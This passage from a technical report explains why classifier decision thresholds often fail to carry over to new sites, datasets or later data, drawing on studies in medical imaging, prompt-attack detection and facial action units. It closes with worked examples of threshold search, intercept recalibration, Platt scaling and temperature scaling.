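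Shrinking or stretching the logits leaves decisions at the 0.5 threshold unchanged only if the scaling is centred on zero. If the logits instead shrink by half around −2, the mean of the negatives, a logit of 2 becomes 0, which is exactly on the threshold, and recall at that threshold falls from 0.84 to 0.50. An overfitted model can produce logits that are too spread out for new cases. Fainter or blurrier inputs may push the logits closer together, though this will often worsen the ranking too.

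A non-linear distortion, such as squaring the scores, can keep them in order but change some logits more than others. An old score of 0.5 becomes 0.25, and restoring it means adding 1.1 to its logit. Restoring an old score of 0.1 takes 2.4, and restoring 0.9 takes only 0.7. Moving the threshold to 0.25 restores every decision that 0.5 used to give. But adding 1.1 to every logit would bring the old score of 0.1 back only to 0.03, so some decisions at a threshold of 0.1 would still differ from the original ones. Adding artificial positives in training can cause this kind of distortion, as can image processing that changes dark and bright areas by different amounts.

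Sensitivity and specificity at one threshold are often not enough to tell these changes apart. Prior shift leaves both unchanged. A constant shift in the scores and a squaring of the scores each lower sensitivity and raise specificity, so they can give identical results at 0.5 but need different corrections at other thresholds.

### When the ranking itself gets worse

In the last row of the table, the class means are closer together, the spread within each class is unchanged, and AUROC falls to 0.76. The best threshold raises F1 only from 0.69 to 0.72, not much better than the 0.67 from flagging everything. A new threshold can't recover the lost performance, because every threshold is applied to the same, worse ranking. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a framework for checking stand-in measurements at Meta, lists poor ranking as the one such failure that needs a new or retrained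 model.

A change of scanner can also cause this problem. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) trained networks on images from one manufacturer's scanners and tested them on images from another's. AUROC, averaged over ten training runs, was generally lower on the unfamiliar scanners, but it was about the same on two sets of CT scans from patients with head and neck cancers.

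Another cause is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label at the source but not elsewhere. Suppose a hospital uses portable X-ray machines for its sickest patients, and a network learns to recognise images from those machines. If a second hospital uses portable machines for everyone, all the scores may rise together, and a higher threshold would help. If a third uses them for some patients regardless of how sick they are, the shortcut raises the scores of some negatives above those of some positives, and changing the threshold can't correct that order.

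AUROC can also fall when the model is still correct. Suppose a clinic sees only the difficult cases from the example, those with scores between 0.12 and 0.88. The scores are as well calibrated as before, and 0.5 still gives the fewest errors, but AUROC drops from 0.92 to 0.78 because the easy cases, which the classifier ranked correctly, are gone. *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* describes a way to separate the effect of patient mix from that of coefficients that no longer hold. The method first calculates how well a model would rank the new patients if all its coefficients were right, which shows how much of the fall comes from the mix of patients. It then recalibrates the predictions to the new data to account for the coefficients that no longer hold.

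### AUROC within a group and across groups

All of these values are for a single group. Researchers often pool several hospitals or populations and report one AUROC, which also counts pairs made up of a positive from one group and a negative from another. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, write the pooled value as a weighted average:

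pooled AUROC = Σᵢ Σⱼ (share of positives in group i) × (share of negatives in group j) × AUROCᵢⱼ

AUROCᵢⱼ is the probability that a random positive from group i outscores a random negative from group j. When i = j, it is the AUROC within that group. In a six-case example with two groups, the pooled AUROC is 0.89, but the AUROC within one group is only 0.50.

For example, suppose two hospitals are the same size. Hospital A has the scores from the earlier example, and every logit at hospital B is 3 lower. AUROC within each hospital is 0.92. A positive from A outscores a negative from B in 99% of pairs, but a positive from B outscores a negative from A in only 64%.

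| Prevalence at A | Prevalence at B | AUROC within each hospital | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.92 | 0.69 |

When prevalence is the same at both hospitals, the pooled AUROC makes the classifier look worse than it is at either one. If the hospital with higher scores also has more positives, the pooled AUROC makes the classifier look better. A classifier that recognised only the hospital, scoring every patient at A above everyone at B and ordering patients at random within each hospital, would have a pooled AUROC of 0.90 in the second row. Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, found the same two biases in simulated data from two centres with identical ROC curves. The pooled curve was too optimistic when 36% of people at one centre and 83% at the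 other had the condition, and too pessimistic when 50% did at both.

A pooled AUROC is sometimes an appropriate measure. González-Pérez and colleagues studied corrections that compare each person's cognitive test score with the scores of unimpaired people of the same age or education. Such a correction doesn't change the ROC curve within each group, but it can make the pooled curve worse. Older people are more often impaired, so a low raw score partly reflects age, which helps predict impairment, and the correction removes that information. Similarly, adding 3 to every logit at hospital B brings the pooled AUROC to 0.92 in all three rows, which lowers it in the second row and raises it in the other two.

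A programme that ranks everyone on one list needs to know how well the scores compare people from different groups, while a hospital deciding which of its own patients to treat needs the AUROC within the hospital. *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data* (van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2014) makes this argument using a model that predicts death after brain injury. Among 2,081 patients at 35 European centres, the overall concordance, a version of AUROC that takes account of when patients died, was 0.80. The average within centres was 0.77, and half of the centres were between 0.70 and 0.81. For a new centre, the 95% prediction interval was 0.60 to 0.95.

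A shared threshold can also work poorly when AUROCs within groups are similar. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, trained a model on data about US defendants to predict who would not reoffend. AUROC was 0.74 among Black defendants and 0.70 among White ones. But a Black defendant who did not reoffend outscored a White defendant who committed a violent offence in only 60% of pairs, compared with 81% when the races were reversed. This difference arose even though the scores were well calibrated within each group.

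### Does a high AUROC predict good decisions?

Opitz (2024) argues in *Schroedinger's Threshold* that benchmarks should not rely on AUROC alone, because anyone who uses a classifier has to choose a threshold before seeing the new labels. AUROC is calculated without choosing a threshold, and that choice may be harder for some classifiers than for others.

Opitz tested the argument on 11 systems that score how faithful a computer-generated text is to its source. The texts came from nine datasets of summaries, dialogues and paraphrases. For each dataset, Opitz used the other eight to fit a logistic curve that turned each system's scores into probabilities, then applied a threshold of 0.5. Average AUROC was 73.9%, but average accuracy was 64.0%. ANLI, a large language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, had the highest AUROC, while Q2, which generates and answers questions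 about the text, had the highest accuracy.

The most extreme case was FactCC, a system that had an AUROC of 75.9% but an accuracy of 18.4% on SummEval, a dataset of summaries. Another system, BLEURT, had exactly the same accuracy, probably because both put every summary in the rarer class. On another dataset, MNBM, BLEU had an accuracy of 89.8% even though this simple count of overlapping words ranked texts no better than chance, with an AUROC of 49.3%. Three other systems had exactly the same accuracy as BLEU, so they probably all gave every text the more common label.

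These results support Opitz's warning, but the gap between 73.9% and 64.0% does not measure the harm from bad thresholds, because AUROC and accuracy would differ even with the best threshold. Siblini and colleagues compared 30 models on each of 614 datasets, choosing the threshold for F1 on separate validation data. The average rank correlation between AUROC and F1 was only 0.53, so the model with the higher AUROC often had the lower F1, even without a move to a new dataset.

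Comparing accuracy throughout is fairer. When Opitz fitted the logistic curve on part of the test dataset, average accuracy was 72.3%, about 8 percentage points higher than with the curve from the other datasets. The scores were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the data used for fitting. It includes the effect of different prevalences as well as shifted scores. Fitting on other datasets of the same type, such as other collections of summaries, was a poor substitute for using labelled texts from the test dataset, with accuracy between 63.8% and 66.9%, depending on the method.

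## How often does a carried-over threshold fail on unseen groups and sites?

Carried-over thresholds fail often enough that a good AUROC in a new group does not guarantee good decisions, but the existing studies are not enough to estimate a failure rate. Some of the tested thresholds flagged almost nothing, others flagged far too much, and a few worked about as well as before. In many cases the classifier's ranking of cases also got worse or positives became rarer, so the threshold caused only part of the problem.

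A threshold can perform nearly as intended on new cases from the same source. In *Beyond Agreement*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to check the names of genes, diseases and chemicals that language models had picked out of biomedical texts. They chose a threshold on validation documents, aiming for 95% precision. On test documents from the same datasets, precision was 93.9%.

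### Low F1 without a bad threshold

*Beyond the Fold* studied facial action units across five datasets. Averaged over 12 action units, F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was 0.19 lower on the held-out dataset than on the training datasets, while AUROC was 0.03 lower. The largest drop was for raising the upper lip, where F1 fell by 0.47 and AUROC by 0.07.

Chance is unlikely to explain changes this large. The researchers also trained and tested on a single dataset, BP4D+, changing only which people were in the test set, and F1 varied by about ±0.065 (a 95% margin, averaged over the action units).

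A difference in prevalence is a more serious alternative explanation. The upper lip is raised in 65% of BP4D+ frames but only 1% of frames in UNBC, a collection of videos of people with shoulder pain, so F1 would fall on UNBC even with a perfectly placed threshold.

The same problem affects raised cheeks, the action unit that had an AUROC of 0.837 but an F1 of 0.419 on UNBC. It appears in 11.5% of UNBC frames, compared with 46% in BP4D, one of the training datasets. The study does not report the best possible F1, but the earlier model with normally distributed logits gives a rough estimate. At this AUROC, the best F1 would be about 0.75 at a prevalence of 46%, but only about 0.47 at 11.5%. By this estimate, a better threshold would have raised F1 on UNBC by only about 0.05, even though the gap between AUROC and F1 looks like a clear threshold failure.

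Another result from the study is much stronger evidence of a bad threshold. In GFT, a dataset of spontaneous expressions, 53% of frames show the movement that dimples the cheeks. Flagging every frame would give an F1 of 0.69, but the classifier's F1 was 0.084, so it almost certainly missed nearly all the positives. Ranking was a problem here too, as AUROC fell more for this action unit than for any other, by an average of 0.12 across the held-out datasets.

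A hospital example resembles the one with raised cheeks. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts which neurocritical-care patients will die in hospital. On patients from a second database, its AUROC was 0.801. At the original threshold, F1 was 0.428 and 70% of the flagged patients survived, but sensitivity was 73% and specificity 74%, about as good a balance as an AUROC of 0.80 normally allows. These figures imply that only about 13% of the patients died, and the best F1 at that prevalence is about 0.45 under the normal model. The many false alarms therefore came mainly from imperfect ranking and the rarity of deaths.

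### Missed positives and false alarms at the same threshold

*When Benchmarks Lie* describes a logistic regression that detects malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations. The benchmark has about 105,000 prompts from 17 datasets. AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation. When each dataset was held out in turn, pooled AUROC fell to 0.912. With activations from three other language models, it fell by between 8 and 16.5 percentage points.

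The 0.5 threshold produced very different error rates across datasets. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.4% of prompts in one harmless dataset but 17% in another, a collection of emails. It caught 99% of prompts in one malicious dataset but 43% in another. Eleven of the 17 datasets, including these four, contain only one class, so AUROC can't be calculated separately for each of them.

In the six datasets with both classes, AUROC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994. It was highest on the safeguard dataset, where accuracy was 96.7%. Safeguard was also one of the two datasets where keeping the 0.5 threshold lowered F1 by less than a point.

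On the other dataset, jayavibhav, accuracy was only 69%. Accuracy on its separate test set was 94.5% when the training data included prompts from jayavibhav. A new threshold could therefore have improved F1 only slightly, and the main problem was how the classifier ranked the prompts.

Keeping 0.5 lowered F1 by 17 points on BIPIA, but 95% of the prompts in that dataset are malicious, so flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.98. AUROC was only 0.655, so the best way to raise F1 was to flag nearly everything. A threshold that low could be useless for a chatbot whose users mostly send harmless prompts. Over all 17 datasets together, the gap was smaller, with an F1 of 0.793 at 0.5 and 0.848 at the best shared threshold.

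The same study tested two ready-made detectors at their default settings, and they failed in opposite ways. One flagged only 4% of harmless prompts but missed 92% of malicious prompts in one category and all of them in another. The other caught nearly all malicious prompts but also flagged 82% of harmless ones. Without an AUROC for either detector, it is unclear how much a different threshold would have helped.

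A threshold can also fail on later data. *X-LocVul* (2026) reports on a detector of security flaws in C and C++ code, with a threshold fixed on validation data. On later code, AUROC was 0.782, but the detector found none of the vulnerable samples in any of five training runs. It flagged only about two in 10,000 safe samples, so the threshold was far too high. Accuracy was still 96.6%, because only 3.4% of the samples were vulnerable. The detector's ranking of samples had probably deteriorated too, since the area under the precision-recall curve was lower than in an earlier test. Under the normal model, even the best threshold would give an F1 of about 0.2.

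Models that rank patients about equally well can also make very different decisions at a default threshold. *Development and external validation of a diagnostic model* compares six models that distinguish major depression from bipolar disorder. In a new group of patients, their AUROCs were all between 0.68 and 0.72, and their balanced accuracies were between 0.63 and 0.64. But their sensitivity ranged from 40% to 67%, and their specificity from 61% to 87%.

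One of the six, a random forest, had a sensitivity of 42% at a threshold of 0.5. The researchers then chose a new threshold by maximising Youden's J on validation data from the original source, without using labels from the new patients, and sensitivity in the new group improved. At least some of the low sensitivity therefore came from the default threshold rather than the move to a new group.

### Does a false-positive budget carry over?

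Some developers choose a threshold by deciding what false alarm rate they can accept. For a rate of 5%, they score a sample of harmless cases and set the threshold at the 95th percentile, so that 5% of the sample scores above it. This requires no positive cases, but it works only if harmless cases in deployment score similarly to those in the sample.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested this method on five detectors of malicious prompts, each applied to four language models. They set thresholds with 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then measured false alarms on prompts from real chatbot users. In ToxicChat, one set of these prompts, the detector MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts, despite a false-alarm budget of 5%. In WildChat, another set, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and language model exceeded the budget.

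Some of this could be chance, because a sample of 200 prompts gives an imprecise threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that chance could plausibly raise the false positive rate to about 9%, but most combinations were above that. Sample size was not the main problem, since MTK produced fewer false positives when they set its threshold with equally small samples from ToxicChat instead of Dolly. Thresholds also carried over better between the two sets of real users' prompts than from Dolly to either one.

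MTK's threshold was too low because Dolly prompts tended to score lower than real users' prompts. Dolly was also one of the sources of harmless examples that MTK uses to calculate its scores, so Dolly prompts were an especially poor stand-in for new ones.

The one combination that stayed within the budget on WildChat flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts but caught only 3.7% of attacks. Its AUROC was 0.63, so it ranked prompts poorly regardless of the threshold.

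A classifier can have a high detection rate because it exceeds the allowed false-positive rate. A logistic regression on one language model's activations caught 95% of attacks with a threshold set on Dolly, but it also flagged 20% of harmless ToxicChat prompts. With a threshold set on ToxicChat, it caught 71% of attacks.

When many cases have similar scores, a small error in the threshold can greatly change the share of attacks caught. For one type of attack on one language model, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 but caught only 11% of attacks when it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts. At a slightly lower threshold, it caught all of them and flagged 7.6% of harmless prompts. For the same type of attack on a second language model, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 but caught only 0.2% of attacks when the target was to flag 5% of harmless prompts.

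Detectors of AI-generated images also raise false alarms. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) found that even mild image processing sharply reduced detectors' performance, largely because they flagged more real photographs as AI-generated. A new threshold would not be enough to fix the worst cases, because on the hardest set of processed images the best ready-made specialist detector had an AUROC of 0.550, barely better than chance. Thresholds and score scales probably matter more in easier tests. In *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026), calibration with labelled images raised one detector's mean accuracy across eight image generators from 91.4% to 96.6%.

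### Failures without a new site

A threshold of 0.5 can fail even on a kind of data the classifier saw in training. In *Performance of federated versus centralized learning for mammography classification*, Ali, Müller and colleagues (2026) trained each network design three times on two public datasets of breast lesions combined, one from scanned film and one from digital mammograms. They then tested it on new images from both.

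On the digital images, the three Swin V2-T networks had a mean AUROC of 0.93 but a mean F1 of 0.13. Mean recall was 0.08 (standard deviation 0.14) and mean precision was 0.33 (standard deviation 0.57). These figures are consistent with two of the networks detecting no malignant lesions and the third detecting about 24% of them with almost no false alarms.

Most of this failure came from the threshold. A lower threshold that caught 90% of malignant lesions would have had a precision of 0.38, which gives an F1 of about 0.53. The rarity of malignant lesions can't explain the failure, because a different network, ResNet-50, had an AUROC of 0.97 and an F1 of 0.91 on the same images at the same threshold.

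The training procedure may have contributed. Ali and colleagues saved the version of each network with the highest AUROC on validation data, regardless of how well its scores worked at a threshold of 0.5.

The networks failed to rank images correctly when they were tested on a type of image missing from their training data. A ResNet-50 trained only on film had an AUROC of 0.53 on digital images, and one trained only on digital images had an AUROC of 0.52 on film. Both scores are close to chance, so no threshold would have made either network useful on the image type it hadn't been trained on.

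The researchers also tried federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without exchanging images. At a threshold of 0.5, the shared ResNet-50 had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.79 on digital images. On film it flagged far more lesions, with a recall of 0.86 but a precision of 0.42. Its F1 on film was 0.57, about the same as the 0.56 from flagging every lesion. Ali and colleagues recommend a separate threshold for each site, but AUROC on film was only 0.62, so a new threshold would have helped little there.

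In another study, a threshold failed between two halves of a single dataset. Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SECURE-AI*, added a second check to a classifier that detects coughs in sound recordings. The check measures how far a recording is from typical coughs, using the features that the network extracts from the sound:

distance = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f is the list of features for the new recording, μ is the average for correctly detected coughs, and the covariance matrix Σ describes how those coughs vary around the average. The system rejects a predicted cough if its distance is above a threshold.

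The researchers calculated μ and Σ from correctly detected coughs in the validation half, then chose the distance threshold on the same half. A threshold of 39.5 gave an F1 of 82.0% on that half but 34.3% on the test half. Recall fell from 71.1% to 21.3%, while precision fell from 96.8% to 88.6%. In the test half, the distance still separated real coughs from false alarms fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.86.

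The threshold failed because the validation coughs had helped define a typical cough. Their mean distance from μ was 30.8, compared with 44.7 for correctly detected coughs in the test half, so a threshold that suited the first group rejected most of the second. Solkhan and colleagues conclude that such thresholds do not carry over between sets of data. But the two halves came from the same dataset and had similar shares of coughs, so the failure is better evidence against using the same coughs both to define a typical cough and to set the threshold. Choosing the threshold on a third set of recordings would probably have avoided much of the problem.

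In the same study, recall fell sharply when the researchers rescaled the scores but kept the old threshold of 0.7. They had divided every logit by 8.57 to make the classifier less overconfident, so a recording needed an original score of at least 0.9993 to reach the threshold. They then chose a new threshold of 0.54, equivalent to about 0.80 on the original scale. With that threshold, F1 on the test half was 64.7%, slightly better than the 62.8% before rescaling.

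### Thresholds that carried over

When BP4D+ was the held-out dataset, a threshold of 0.5 worked well for four of the five most common facial movements (action units), with F1 between 0.85 and 0.89. Training and testing within BP4D+ gave only slightly higher values, between 0.86 and 0.90. These four movements were also common in BP4D, which stayed in the training data, and the prevalence of each differed by less than 12 percentage points between the two datasets. For the fifth, dimpled cheeks, F1 was 0.67, compared with 0.82 when training and testing within BP4D+, and AUROC was 0.70, compared with 0.81.

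*Development and external validation of a machine learning model* describes a threshold of 0.30 that carried over well to a second centre. The model predicts which patients will need a permanent shunt to drain fluid from the brain after a haemorrhage, and the researchers fixed the threshold before testing the model there. Sensitivity was 92% in the original validation and 87.5% at the second centre, specificity was 84% and 86%, and F1, calculated from the published counts, was 0.74 and 0.75. AUROC fell by less than 0.03, and the share of patients who needed a shunt was similar, at 22% and 24%. However, the second centre had only 24 patients who needed a shunt, so its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 97%.

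*Detection of basal cell carcinoma on whole-slide images from Mohs micrographic surgery* reports a mostly successful test of software that detects a common skin cancer on microscope slides. The researchers tested it at two outside hospitals, in Finland and the Netherlands, without adjusting the threshold for either. F1 fell from 0.97 on the original test set to 0.90 at the Finnish hospital and 0.88 at the Dutch one. At the Dutch hospital, recall fell from 99% to 81% while specificity rose from 94% to 99%, so a slightly lower threshold might have worked better there. At the Finnish hospital, AUROC also fell, from 0.998 to 0.949.

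### Why these results don't give a failure rate

The table compares the main results. Its last column gives the most likely explanation for each one, which is partly a matter of judgement.

| Task and test data | AUROC | Result at the fixed threshold | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised cheeks, UNBC held out | 0.84 | F1 0.42 | Rare positives |
| Malicious prompts, each dataset held out | 0.91, down from 0.996 | F1 0.79, against 0.85 at best | Worse ranking and a poor threshold |
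| Code flaws, later code | 0.78 | F1 0 | Threshold too high, rare positives |
| MTK, real users' prompts | 0.91 to 0.96 | 12% to 27% false alarms, against a budget of 5% | Threshold too low |
| Swin V2-T, digital mammograms like those in training | 0.93 | F1 0.13 | Threshold too high |
| ResNet-50 trained on film, digital mammograms | 0.53 | F1 0.23 | Ranking lost |
| Cough check, other half of the dataset | 0.86 | F1 0.34, down from 0.82 | Threshold too strict |
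| Skin cancer, Finnish hospital | 0.95, down from 0.998 | F1 0.90, down from 0.97 | Small loss of ranking |
| Need for a shunt, second centre | Down by less than 0.03 | F1 0.75, up from 0.74 | None |

This table cannot show how often thresholds fail in practice, because its tests are not a random sample of classifiers in use. Researchers who study distribution shift look for datasets that differ, such as film and digital mammograms, which makes failures more likely. Developers who test their own medical models may be more inclined to publish successes.

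The results within a study are not independent either. Tehabsim and colleagues found failures in 19 of 20 combinations on WildChat, but all 20 thresholds came from the same curated dataset, Dolly. This is strong evidence against using Dolly to predict false alarms among real users, but much weaker evidence about other pairs of datasets.

Some tests on outside data can't show whether a threshold carries over. In *TRUST* (2026), researchers applied a breast-screening model to a second dataset, choosing a new threshold on 20% of the cases before testing on the rest. The results show how the model performs after local adjustment, but not how the old threshold would have performed.

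## How is a classifier recalibrated from a small labelled sample?

Labelled cases from a new group can be used in two ways. Threshold refitting keeps the old scores and moves the threshold. Score recalibration converts the old scores into new probabilities, and the threshold then depends on how serious each type of error is or on the measure to be maximised. In both methods, the labelled cases are the calibration set and must be kept separate from the test cases.

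| Method | Numbers fitted | Needed from the target | New probabilities? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold search | 1 | Labelled cases | No | Unchanged |
| False-positive cap | 1 | Negative cases | No | Unchanged |
| Intercept-only recalibration | 1 | Labelled cases | Yes | Unchanged |
| Platt scaling | 2 | Labelled cases | Yes | Unchanged if the slope is positive |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | Labelled cases | Yes | Unchanged |
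| Binning | 1 per bin | Labelled cases | Yes | Can change |
| Isotonic regression | 1 per step | Labelled cases | Yes | Can change |
| Correction to a known prevalence | 0 | The prevalence | Yes | Unchanged |
| EM method | 1 | Unlabelled cases | Yes | Unchanged |

The first two methods change only decisions. The others change the probabilities, which usually changes the decisions at a fixed threshold too.

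### Searching for a threshold

The simplest method is to try every threshold on the calibration set, calculate F1, Youden's J or the total misclassification cost at each one, and keep the best. Moving the threshold changes the predictions only when it passes a case's score, so 20 cases with different scores give only 21 distinct choices.

The invented calibration set below has 20 cases, 8 of them positive, with logits spaced 0.3 apart. The classifier ranks them fairly well (AUROC 0.83), but a threshold of 0.5 flags four cases and misses five of the eight positives. Each row shows the result of setting the threshold at that case's score. The cost column counts a false positive as 1 and a false negative as 9. The last two columns give recalibrated probabilities, explained below.

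| Score | Label | F1 | Youden's J | Cost | After intercept shift | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.731 | Positive | 0.22 | 0.13 | 63 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 0.668 | Positive | 0.40 | 0.25 | 54 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 0.599 | Negative | 0.36 | 0.17 | 55 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 0.525 | Positive | 0.50 | 0.29 | 46 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 0.450 | Positive | 0.62 | 0.42 | 37 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 0.378 | Positive | 0.71 | 0.54 | 28 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
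| 0.310 | Negative | 0.67 | 0.46 | 29 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 0.250 | Positive | 0.75 | 0.58 | 20 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 0.198 | Negative | 0.71 | 0.50 | 21 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.154 | Negative | 0.67 | 0.42 | 22 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 0.119 | Positive | 0.74 | 0.54 | 13 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 0.091 | Negative | 0.70 | 0.46 | 14 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 0.069 | Negative | 0.67 | 0.38 | 15 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 0.052 | Negative | 0.64 | 0.29 | 16 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
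| 0.039 | Positive | 0.70 | 0.42 | 7 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 0.029 | Negative | 0.67 | 0.33 | 8 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 0.022 | Negative | 0.64 | 0.25 | 9 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 0.016 | Negative | 0.62 | 0.17 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 0.012 | Negative | 0.59 | 0.08 | 11 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.009 | Negative | 0.57 | 0.00 | 12 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

F1 and J are both highest at a threshold of 0.25, where F1 is 0.75, up from 0.50 at the old threshold. Any threshold above 0.198 and up to 0.250 gives the same decisions, so the midpoint would do equally well. The cost is lowest at a threshold of 0.039, the lowest score among the positives.

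A threshold search assumes that future cases will resemble the calibration set, but not that the scores have changed in any particular way. However, the chosen threshold can depend on chance features of that set. If the case scored 0.198 were positive instead of negative, the threshold with the best F1 would drop from 0.25 to 0.119. The search must also be repeated if the relative weight of false positives and false negatives changes.

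### Shifting every logit by the same amount

Intercept-only recalibration adds one number, b, to every logit:

new logit = old logit + b

The right b makes the mean new probability equal the share of positives in the calibration set. Raising b raises every probability, so only one value works, and a computer can find it by trial and error. In the example, the mean score is 0.24 but 40% of the cases are positive, which requires b = 1.18. A new probability of 0.5 corresponds to an old logit of −1.18, or an old score of 0.24.

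This correction is exact if only prevalence changes, or if the new site shifts every logit equally. It cannot fix scores that are too spread out or too close together. It also fails if the calibration set has no positives or no negatives, because b then has no finite value.

### Platt scaling: a shift and a slope

Platt scaling fits a second number, the slope a:

new logit = a × old logit + b

This is a logistic regression with the old logit as its only input. Fitting it means choosing a and b to minimise log loss on the calibration set, without changing the original classifier. In the example, a = 0.87 and b = 1.00, so the old scores were too low and slightly too spread out. The cases stay in the same order if the slope a is positive, but a negative slope would reverse the order and turn an AUROC of 0.83 into 0.17, so the sign is worth checking when there are few labels.

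Two numbers can correct a shift and a stretch, but not a bend. There is also a risk with very small samples. If every positive happens to score higher than every negative, a steeper slope always fits better, and the best slope is infinite. The original version of the method avoids this by replacing the labels 1 and 0 with less extreme targets. Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, give them as

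target for positives = (N₊ + 1) / (N₊ + 2)
target for negatives = 1 / (N₋ + 2)

where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With 8 positives and 12 negatives, the targets are 0.90 and 0.07. Lin and colleagues also prove that the fitting problem is convex, so a suitable algorithm always reaches the best fit. The algorithm published with the original method had no such guarantee, and its code contained a bug.

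With these targets, the example gives a = 0.651 and b = 0.695, a noticeably flatter curve. The next table compares the thresholds from each method, converted back to the old scores, with the number of cases flagged in brackets. For the recalibrated scores, the threshold is a probability of 0.5 to minimize errors, half the best expected F1 to maximize F1, the prevalence (0.4) to maximize J, and 0.1 for the 9-to-1 cost.

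| Aim | Threshold search | Intercept only | Platt, ordinary labels | Platt, softened targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors | 0.25 (8) or 0.38 (6) | 0.24 (8) | 0.24 (8) | 0.26 (7) |
| Highest F1 | 0.25 (8) | 0.15 (10) | 0.14 (10) | 0.11 (11) |
| Highest J | 0.25 (8) | 0.17 (9) | 0.17 (9) | 0.16 (9) |
| Lowest cost | 0.039 (15) | 0.033 (15) | 0.025 (16) | 0.012 (19) |

When the goal is the fewest errors, all the methods can give similar thresholds, all far from the old 0.5. The thresholds differ more when the goal is the highest F1. Flagging ten cases gives an F1 of only 0.67 on the calibration set, against 0.75 for the threshold search, but this comparison favours the search because its threshold was chosen on these same cases. The fitted curves smooth out the accidental order of labels near the threshold.

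The lowest-cost row shows that the softened targets stop Platt scaling from giving probabilities close to 0, because even a known negative has a target of 0.07 rather than 0. As a result, only one of the 20 cases has a new probability below 0.1. Softening protects against an infinite slope, but with so few labels it can make a low threshold almost useless.

The name "Platt scaling" also covers a slightly different method. Tasche notes that some authors compute the new logit as a × score + b, using the score itself rather than its logit. No values of a and b leave the scores unchanged, so this version distorts scores that are already calibrated.

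### A real intercept correction: Smart Triage

Smart Triage is a logistic regression that uses nine measurements, such as temperature, heart rate and difficulty breathing, to sort sick children as they arrive at a hospital. Researchers developed it in Uganda, and *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model* (Kigo, Kamau and colleagues, 2024) tested it at two hospitals in Kenya. The outcome to be predicted was mainly admission for more than 24 hours, but also included early death, readmission and referral to another hospital.

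At the first hospital, 226 of 2,539 children (8.9%) had the outcome. AUROC was 0.826, but the predicted risks were too high. The researchers lowered the intercept from −32.888 to −34.393, which subtracts 1.505 from every child's logit and so divides the predicted odds by 4.5. The intercept is so far below zero partly because the formula adds 0.819 for every degree of body temperature, or about 30 at 37°C.

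The model originally classified a child as non-urgent below a threshold of 0.08 and as an emergency above 0.40. After the correction, Kigo and colleagues changed these thresholds to 0.026 and 0.13. The new upper threshold is equivalent to the old one, because dividing the odds at 0.40 by 4.5 gives a probability of 0.13, so the number of children classified as emergencies fell only from 463 to 458.

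The lower threshold was effectively raised. The old threshold of 0.08 becomes 0.019 on the new scale, so the new threshold of 0.026 is equivalent to about 0.11 on the old scale. The non-urgent group grew from 1,049 children to 1,331, and the number in it who had the outcome rose from 17 to 23. Recalibration kept the children in the same order, so these increases came from the choice of threshold.

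Whether the thresholds should move depends on why the hospital chose them. If it chose 0.40 because it can treat about a fifth of children as emergencies, the threshold should move with the scores, and the correction then does not change triage. If it chose 0.40 because that level of risk justifies emergency treatment, the threshold should stay at 0.40, and only children who scored at least 0.75 before the correction would count as emergencies.

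The calibration slope at this hospital was 0.72, so the predicted risks were also too spread out, and a new intercept can't correct that. After the intercept correction, a Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares predicted and observed numbers in groups of increasing risk, still found a poor fit (p < 0.01). At the second hospital the slope was 1.00, and after a similar correction the test found no clear misfit (p = 0.31). These results would be expected if the first hospital needed Platt scaling and the second needed only a shift. However, the second hospital had only 112 children with the outcome, so the test was less able to detect a misfit there.

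Kigo and colleagues also give a shortcut formula for the correction:

b = ln(odds of the observed frequency / odds of the mean predicted risk)

The formula is exact only if every case has the same score. In the 20-case example, it gives b = 0.77 instead of 1.18, so the mean probability rises to 0.34 instead of 0.40. Fitting the intercept directly avoids this shortfall.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a positive number T, the temperature:

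new logit = old logit / T

A temperature above 1 moves all scores towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them away. The method is Platt scaling without the shift, so it suits a classifier that is overconfident or underconfident but otherwise well centred. Silva Filho and colleagues point out that using a single parameter helps prevent overfitting on small datasets, but can't produce the right curve if the scores need any other kind of correction.

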